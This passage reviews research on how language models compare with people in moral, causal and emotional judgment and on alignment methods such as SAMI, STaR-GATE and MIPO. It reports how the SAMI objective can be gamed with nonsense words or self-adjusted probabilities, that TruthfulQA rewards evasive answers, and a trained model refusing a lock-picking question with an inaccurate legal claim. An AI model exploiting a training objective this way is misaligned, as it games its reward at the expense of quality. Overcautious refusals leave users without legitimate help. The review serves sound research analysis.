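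A hundred people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 judged 80 items from ten scenarios. People found an action less permissible when the harm was avoidable (an estimated difference of 0.24) and slightly less permissible when the harm was a means to an end (0.09). In both cases, they were also more inclined to say that the protagonist had intended the harm. Both models' ratings shifted in the same directions, though the models often avoided the question about intention by giving a neutral answer or the lowest rating.

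Fränken and colleagues report no clear difference in how people judged acting and failing to act. But their estimate for permissibility is 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.15, so people were slightly more lenient towards protagonists who acted. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The study's design may explain this result, because failing to act meant letting a colleague go ahead, and people may not think it is their job to stop a colleague.

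GPT-4 distinguished means from side effects in these dilemmas, but no model clearly did so in MoCa. One possible reason is that the generated stories use phrases like "as a means to", whereas readers of MoCa's older stories often have to infer the role of the harm.

Another problem with templates is deciding which answer is right. For *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024), Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues generated 1,280 questions about emotions, such as how Amy feels when the college she wanted rejects her. They took the expected answers from psychological theory, and 567 people also took the test. In stories that varied how safe and how expected an outcome was, individuals picked the majority's emotion 69% of the time. The theory's answer matched people's only 41% of the time, so the researchers scored models against the majority's answers instead.

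By this measure, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro often did as well as a typical person. When asked to reason step by step, Claude inferred what had happened from a character's emotions 89% of the time in these stories, compared with 76% for people. But it was worse than people at inferring whether the character felt safe, scoring 61% to their 70%. A model can beat the typical person without understanding emotions better, because always giving the most popular answer would score 100%.

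Zhang, She and colleagues (2023), in *You are what you're for*, used language models to study whether people could learn from language alone that things have an essence beneath their appearance. In one story, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm, and the question is which of the two the result is. Across many such pairs, GPT-3 was 80 percentage points more likely to classify something as a new thing if its purpose had changed, for example from producing eggs to breaking down organic matter, but only 11 points more likely if its appearance had changed. For BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the differences were 15 and 6 points.

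When Zhang and colleagues gave a smaller version of GPT-3 the materials from earlier human studies, its agreement with the majority ranged from 7% to 91%. The results suggest that a model can learn from text to give more weight to purpose than to appearance, but they can't show that children learn it that way.

### How newer models compare

Those scores all come from models released by 2024. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Gerstenberg co-authored, is the broadest recent comparison. It tests 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 experiments from 100 papers. Its main measure is R², the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's. A score of 1 means the model's answers rise and fall exactly in line with people's.

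Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall scores, with .59 on text, .58 on images and .43 on video. When the researchers randomly split the human participants into two groups and compared them in the same way, the scores were between .92 and .95. Counting only experiments with enough individual human data lowers Gemini's video score to .23. Progress on text has been slow. GPT-4o scored .52 and the much newer GPT-5.2 scored .51. Among open-weight models, larger ones matched people better, but after adjusting for size, newer ones did no better on text.

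CogGym includes some of Gerstenberg's own research, and its example of a converted experiment comes from a 2012 study by Gerstenberg and Goodman. The researchers also reran 15 experiments with new participants, including two video experiments listed as "Wu (2023)" and "Sosa (2021)". The first is probably an early version of the helping-and-hindering study, and the second is probably a study of moral judgment and intuitive physics. Gerstenberg co-wrote both studies. Gemini scored .90 on the Wu experiment and .15 on the Sosa experiment. If those are the right studies, Gemini closely matched people's judgments of agents on a grid but not of more realistic physical scenes. That would fit the wider results, in which physical reasoning was Gemini's weakest topic.

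Noise in the human data can't explain most of the gap between models and people. In the 15 reruns, the new participants' average answers matched the original ones at .84, while Gemini's answers matched them at .62.

Some evidence counts against another possible explanation, that models differ from people because they reason better, but only 11 experiments reported accuracy. In these, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Gemini also matched people more closely in the experiments where it was more accurate relative to them. If better reasoning were causing the differences, one would expect the opposite.

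Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, so some of the material was probably in its training data. But it didn't match people significantly better on experiments whose titles it recalled more accurately.

Language models still have trouble inferring beliefs from actions. In one experiment, pirates walk close to a treasure map without picking it up, then go straight to a spot and dig. People infer that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, rating this at 82 out of 100 on average. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 28 and GPT-5.2 averaged 36. The researchers picked this example because the models did badly on it. The scene is an image, so part of the problem may be vision. In one answer, GPT-5.2 wrongly said that the pirates had made a detour to get the map.

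Being better at maths and coding doesn't seem to make a model better at moral reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) tests models on 1,000 moral scenarios and scores their reasoning against more than 23,000 criteria that experts consider important. Models' results on maths, coding and science benchmarks didn't predict their scores.

### Should models match people?

Nie and colleagues call their measure "agreement" rather than "accuracy" because they don't assume that more agreement is better. People in their study were more lenient towards protagonists whose own lives were at stake. Several models tended to be less lenient towards them, and the researchers suggest that we may want this from a machine with no life of its own to protect.

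Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found a larger disagreement in healthcare. In the scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of behaviour such as heavy drinking or smoking. The researchers compared 12 models, in 19 configurations, with people from an earlier study. Models and people held that patient about equally responsible for the behaviour, at 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale.

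When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose the other patient. Models did so 9.4% of the time with reasoning turned on and 24.7% without it, because most models almost always opted for a random choice instead. They also rated it more unfair to decide based on the patient's behaviour, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 for people. Models that rated the patient highly responsible usually acknowledged this in their written reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of fairness.

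Models also rated patients as much less responsible if the patients had no way to learn about the risks, whereas people's ratings barely changed. Here the models' ratings were closer than people's to Chockler and Halpern's definition, under which blame depends on what someone could have known.

Hosseini and colleagues don't endorse the human answer, and there are good reasons not to. Many people think doctors shouldn't ration treatment by past behaviour. But a doctor who reads in the model's output that a patient is responsible could wrongly assume that the model's recommendation takes this into account.

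Predicting people's judgments is different from sharing them. A hospital's AI adviser should be able to predict that most people would favour the patient who never drank, even if it recommends a lottery. Most of these tests ask for one answer and compare it with people's, so they can't show whether a model shares people's judgments or only predicts them.

CogGym also asks models to predict how a group of people would answer. On text experiments, the median distance between Gemini's predictions and people's answers was .11, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. When the researchers instead asked Gemini ten times for its own answer, the distance was .29. The distance is larger partly because a model tends to repeat its answer, while people disagree with each other. Still, a model's own answers can understate how well it can predict what people say.

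### Writing a program for each situation

In all these tests, the language model gives its judgment directly, so it is unclear how it reached that judgment. The reasoning in Gerstenberg's earlier models is explicit, but a researcher has to write a probabilistic program for each type of scene, such as colliding balls or agents on a grid.

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which Gerstenberg co-authored, combines the two approaches. A language model reads a description of a situation and writes a probabilistic program for it, and the program then does the inference. For example, if a story reports the results of several tug-of-war matches and mentions that one player had a sore wrist, the program could infer how strong that player is.

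1. The language model decides what matters, such as each player's strength, effort and injuries.
2. It writes code that says how these combine to decide a match, with random steps for whatever the story leaves open.
3. The program considers many possible sets of strengths and gives more weight to those that make the reported results likely.
4. The weighted results give a range of estimates for the player's strength.

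The language model supplies general knowledge, such as that a sore wrist makes it harder to pull a rope. The program keeps the estimates consistent with each other and with the results. Wong and colleagues tested the method on stories about sports, some of which included details that no researcher had planned for. The method matched people's judgments better than the same language model did alone, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

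Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, split the work in a similar way for causal judgments. A language model picks out facts such as whether someone broke a norm or acted intentionally, and a fixed set of rules turns them into a yes-or-no answer. This method consistently brought models closer to the benchmark's human answers. But GPT-4o wrote 930 of the benchmark's 1,093 stories by reworking older ones, and the researchers kept the original answers without asking people to judge the new versions. The new versions also contain fewer explicit causal clues, so people might answer some of them differently.

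Writing out the program lets a researcher check which causes the language model included and change one to see what happens, but it doesn't guarantee that the model included the right ones. If the model leaves out the sore wrist, the program will treat the player's losses as signs of weakness, even if its calculations are correct.

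## Training assistants to follow people's wishes, and helping users check them

Even a model that judges stories as people do has to find out what its own user wants. A wish is a hidden cause of what someone says and does, just as the forgotten wallet was the hidden cause of the man turning round on his way to work. The main argument for using cognitive science in AI alignment is that an assistant has to infer its user's goals from behaviour, and psychologists have models of how people make this inference about each other.

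In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe human values as hidden, dependent on context and liable to change. They say the ratings developers use to train models are distorted evidence of those values, because irrelevant options and arbitrary starting numbers can shift people's choices. The proposal lists Noah Goodman as a speaker but doesn't mention Gerstenberg. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and others name five weaknesses in human supervision of AI, including limited counterfactual reasoning.

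Gerstenberg's own public statements are narrower. In Stanford HAI's *Modeling How People Make Causal Judgments* (2021), he said that AI systems need to understand people to be useful to them, and perhaps need a model of causality similar to people's. He also warned that a system with the wrong causal model will produce strange counterfactuals. In Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), he said that when an AI explains that A caused B, people will assume that B wouldn't have happened without A, so they will misunderstand a system that uses "cause" differently. Gerstenberg does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic risks from AI or on AI regulation.

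He and Goodman co-wrote three papers on training assistants, with Jan-Philipp Fränken as first or joint first author.

### Learning a group's norms by watching

Developers can tell a model how to behave by giving it a constitution, a short list of written principles such as "do not be hateful". But the principles may reflect the preferences of whoever wrote them. In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) explored an alternative in which the assistant works out a group's norms from how its members treat each other.

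They tested it with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum such as $10 with another player, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. GPT-4 played every part, and the simulated users all followed a policy that the assistant couldn't see, such as "be selfish when making offers". The simulation ran as follows:

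1. The assistant starts with a random policy, written in words.
2. The users play eight games with each other and two with the assistant.
3. A separate copy of GPT-4 reads the games and rewrites the assistant's policy to match how the users behaved.
4. The assistant plays again with the new policy, without seeing the earlier games. There are five rounds in all.

The aim is the same as in inverse planning, but a language model makes the inference by reading the games and writing down a policy.

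Selfish users always offered nothing and altruistic users always offered everything. The assistant's offers closely matched the users' offers after a single revision. When 80% of users were selfish and 20% altruistic, the assistant ended up selfish in about 80% of the 20 simulations and altruistic in the rest. Fränken and colleagues count this as learning the group's mix of policies. But the assistant adopted a single policy in each simulation, so it never represented the group as divided.

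The assistant did worse with an unfamiliar currency. After learning to be selfish with dollars, it had to divide grams of medicine, and its offers moved strongly towards a default that the researchers had set to altruistic. Unfamiliar amounts of money had a similar effect. The assistant therefore failed to match the users' policy, which covered all offers. However, the games it had learned from involved only money, so they were equally consistent with "be selfish" and "be selfish with money".

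The assistant also learned more slowly when altruistic users made their offers rudely, and it still didn't fully match them after five rounds. Selfish users who flattered the other player had a similar effect. The offers were as clear as before, so the wording must have interfered with the assistant's inference.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) extends learning from behaviour to records of real conversations with chatbots, without any ratings. Training on these conversations made models better at following instructions and no worse at other tasks. But the researchers still used simulated users to test whether a model could adapt to one person's preferences over time.

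### Asking the right questions

An assistant can also ask people what they want. Someone who requests a pasta recipe may not think to mention being vegetarian, and a model that answers at once will have to guess. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a model to ask useful questions first. They used three language models:

- The **Questioner**, a small model called mistral-7b-instruct, receives a task and can ask about the user.
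- The **Roleplayer** answers as a fictional user, following a hidden profile.
- The **Oracle**, GPT-4, sees the profile and writes an ideal answer to the task.

For each combination of task and profile, the Questioner and Roleplayer hold ten conversations of up to three turns each. Each conversation then gets a score:

score = log P(ideal answer | task, conversation)

The probability comes from the original Questioner, before any training. If a question reveals that the user is vegetarian, the Oracle's vegetarian recipe becomes more likely, and the score rises. The researchers keep only the best of the ten conversations and train the Questioner on the questions it asked there and the answer it gives to the task afterward. They leave out the Roleplayer's replies so that the Questioner doesn't learn to imitate users.

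After two rounds of this, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. With other models playing the user, the figure peaked at 65% and 62%. When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on questions, it lost the ability to answer. When they trained it on the Oracle's ideal answers instead of its own, it started making up details about users, because those answers drew on facts that had not come up in the conversation.

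Better questions explain only part of the improvement, because the trained model had also learned to use what users told it. When the original model wrote the final answers using the trained model's conversations, the judge preferred its answers in only 57% of comparisons, and that share fell back to 50% after a third round.

The Oracle's answers may not be what people want, either. One fictional user, Zara, is an astrophysicist who receives mysterious letters from a stranger. Asked how to prepare for a job interview, the Oracle advises Zara to expect surprising questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A real applicant might prefer plain advice. The score also doesn't penalize asking questions, and the researchers decided when the questions stopped, so the model didn't learn when a question is worth the user's time.

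### Tying answers to principles

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) presents SAMI, a method for training a model to follow principles that a user or developer has already stated. SAMI starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, and needs no human ratings or example answers.

The idea is that a pretrained model already connects principles weakly with the behaviour they describe, and training can strengthen the connection. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For a query x, a constitution c and a response y, it is

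I(Y; C | X) = average of log [ P(y | c, x) / P(y | x) ]

This is zero if the constitution makes no difference to the response. It is too hard to calculate exactly, so SAMI raises a lower bound on it. Another language model writes principles and their opposites, which the researchers combine into different constitutions. The model being trained then writes a response yⱼ under each constitution cⱼ. With N constitutions, the objective is the average of

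1/(2N) × Σⱼ { log [ P(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / meanₖ P(yₖ | x, cⱼ) ] + log [ P(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / meanₖ P(yⱼ | x, cₖ) ] }

The part before the plus sign compares different responses under the same constitution. The part after it compares different constitutions for the same response.

Suppose the task is to summarize a post, and the constitutions are "be concise" and "be long-winded". The table gives invented probabilities, in trillionths, that the model would write each summary.

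| Constitution | Short summary, written under "be concise" | Long summary, written under "be long-winded" |
|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | 6 | 2 |
| "Be long-winded" | 4 | 3 |

In each column, the matching constitution accounts for 60% of the total (6 of 10 for the short summary and 3 of 5 for the long one). In the rows, the matching summary accounts for 6 of 8 under "be concise" (75%) but only 3 of 7 under "be long-winded" (43%), so this model is more likely to write the short summary even when told to be long-winded.

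With two constitutions, each term in the objective is the logarithm of twice one of these shares, and the four terms average 0.15. If training changed the top row to 8 and 1 and the bottom row to 2 and 4, the average would rise to 0.45. The highest possible average is log 2, or about 0.69.

Fränken and colleagues took the objective from earlier machine learning research, not from the psychology of causal judgment. Still, comparing one response under two constitutions looks a little like asking if the constitution was a whether-cause of the response.

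They tested SAMI on 250 queries for each type of task, with GPT-4 judging which of two responses better followed the principles. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's response over one from the same model before training, and over one from mistral-7b-instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

| Trained model | Task | Principles written by | Win rate against itself before training | Win rate against mistral-7b-instruct |
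|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | Helpful dialogue | Claude Opus | 66% | 54% |
| mistral-7b | Harmless dialogue | Claude Opus | 77% | 57% |
| mistral-7b | Summarization | mistral-7b-instruct | 71% | 47% |
| mistral-7b | Summarization | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| mixtral-8x7b | Summarization | mistral-7b-instruct | 63% | 65% |
| mixtral-8x7b | Summarization | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

Fränken and colleagues conclude from the dialogue results that SAMI aligns models better than ordinary instruction training. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 54% and 57%, since the standard error with 250 comparisons is about three percentage points.

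They highlight the 65% for mixtral-8x7b because a weaker model wrote its principles. However, the opponent was that weaker model, which mixtral-8x7b already slightly outperformed before SAMI. Against its own earlier version, mixtral-8x7b had a win rate of 63%. The weaker model's principles worked about as well as Claude's, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But coming up with "concise" and "comprehensive" as principles for a summary is much easier than judging whether an expert's answer is correct.

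SAMI also worked with principles that weren't used in training. The researchers trained a larger model, llama3-70b, on 15 summarization principles and tested it on five others, from a list that included "talk like a pirate". It beat its earlier version 63% of the time on the new principles, and 67% when it reasoned about them before writing.

### Why a traceable answer can still be bad

SAMI's objective rewards responses that are easy to trace to their constitutions, regardless of their quality. A model could score well by adding a particular nonsense word under one constitution and a different one under the other. Fränken and colleagues report that training for too long can produce "gibberish". They prevent this by training very little, with two small updates to the model in the first round, four in the second and six in the third, restarting from the original model each time. They also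 tried a common remedy, penalizing changes in the model's behaviour, but it didn't help in early tests.

SAMI also tends to make responses longer. To stop this from inflating the dialogue results, the researchers calculated separate win rates for cases where the trained model's response was longer and cases where it wasn't, then averaged the two. For summaries, they included conciseness among the principles, and the responses got shorter.

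In their example about picking a lock, the original model gives instructions, while the trained model declines, says that picking locks is illegal in most jurisdictions and recommends a locksmith. The trained model's answer clearly follows from a principle of harmlessness, but picking your own lock is legal in many places, and the training objective doesn't check facts. It also doesn't favour good principles over bad ones, since training includes both. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could help train models to follow harmful principles.

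### What later researchers changed

*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024), a follow-up to the original work, tested SAMI on maths problems. SAMI raised accuracy by a few percentage points, less than ordinary training on the same good answers did. The two principles were "Think step by step" and "Write in LaTeX", a typesetting format. The objective weights them equally, though only the first is much help in solving a problem.

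Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *ENIGMA*, combined a SAMI-style objective with reinforcement learning that rewarded a small model for setting out its reasoning in the right format. They also limited how far the model's internal representations could move. They took their principles from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's editorial standards and had a language model write the opposites. One set of opposites mostly reused the original wording with simple negations, while another described clearly different ways of working. They tested the models on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

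| Training | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| Format reward with random noise, no SAMI-style objective | 18.3% | 33.9% |
| SAMI-style objective, poorly contrasted principles | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| SAMI-style objective, clearly contrasted principles | 20.5% | 50.2% |

Responses from the two SAMI-style versions were about equally easy to trace to their principles, but one version became much more truthful and the other much less. Seneque and colleagues describe the worse result as "style over substance". This illustrates that responses can be easy to trace to principles without being good, but the experiment used a single small model. All the GPQA scores are also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the gain may come from answers in a more readable format. TruthfulQA can also reward evasion, as when the better model was asked what happens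 if you eat watermelon seeds and replied "I have no comment", which counts as correct.

SAMI calculates its probabilities with the model that it is training, so the model can improve its score by changing those probabilities without giving better answers. Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, use a fixed copy of the original model instead. For example, two users might ask for an explanation of random variables, one with a maths PhD and the other in seventh grade. The method, MIPO, pairs an answer written for the right user with one written for the wrong user or for nobody in particular, then trains the model to prefer the right one. In effect, it rewards

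log P₀(answer | question, user) − log P₀(answer | question)

where P₀ is the probability under the original model. The method also works without a separate constitution or user description, by treating an answer to some other question as the wrong one. This let Nam and colleagues use it on maths and multiple-choice questions, where average scores rose by roughly one to eight percentage points, depending on the model.

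Nam and colleagues compared MIPO with SAMI on personalized answers, using five models and three datasets. The two methods' average win rates were within three points of each other in 13 of the 15 comparisons, even though Nam and colleagues reported only the best of several versions of MIPO. The two larger differences, of 6 and 10 points in MIPO's favour, both came from the same small model. A reinforcement learning method that scored answers with the model being trained usually did worse than MIPO, and they take this as support for using a fixed scorer. But SAMI also uses the model being trained and did about as well as MIPO, so the choice of scorer can't be the whole explanation.

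### Helping users catch mistakes

In all three papers Gerstenberg co-wrote on training assistants, language models played the users or judged the answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which Gerstenberg also co-wrote, studied real people's overreliance on AI, which means accepting its advice when it is wrong.

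Earlier experiments had mostly found that explaining an AI's advice didn't help people spot its errors, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh effort against benefit when deciding whether to accept the advice, check it, or do the task themselves. Accepting it takes no effort, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. In some earlier studies, reading the AI's explanation of a passage took about as much effort as reading the passage itself, so people had little reason to use the explanation.

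To test this, they ran five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI:

- In easy mazes, people accepted wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, they accepted it less often with one.
- In two further studies, explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more.
- When a correct answer earned more money, people accepted less wrong advice.
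- The last study measured how much money an explanation was worth to people. They valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

These results suggest that overreliance is not an unavoidable bias. But explanations work unusually well for mazes, because anyone can follow a path the AI highlights and see whether it reaches the exit, which is much easier than searching for a route. An explanation of a medical diagnosis is rarely so easy to check.

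Other research gives little reason to expect the same benefit in most tasks. *In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023 review that includes the maze experiments, concludes that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either would alone. Chen, Liao and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, also report that earlier studies found no consistent benefit and that explanations can lead people to rely on AI even more than they should. They focus instead on how people reconcile the AI's advice with their own intuition. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that experienced users sometimes distrust AI too much.

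The cost–benefit account can accommodate explanations that don't help, because it predicts no benefit when checking is as hard as doing the task. But it could explain any failure this way after the fact. A stricter test would measure the effort of checking beforehand and use it to predict which explanations will work, in tasks messier than a maze. Such a test matters more now that so many people use language models. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, call for researchers to routinely measure overreliance on these models. On the cost–benefit account, a chatbot's long written justification may do little to reduce overreliance, while a link to the exact sentence that supports an answer could do more, because a user can check it in seconds.
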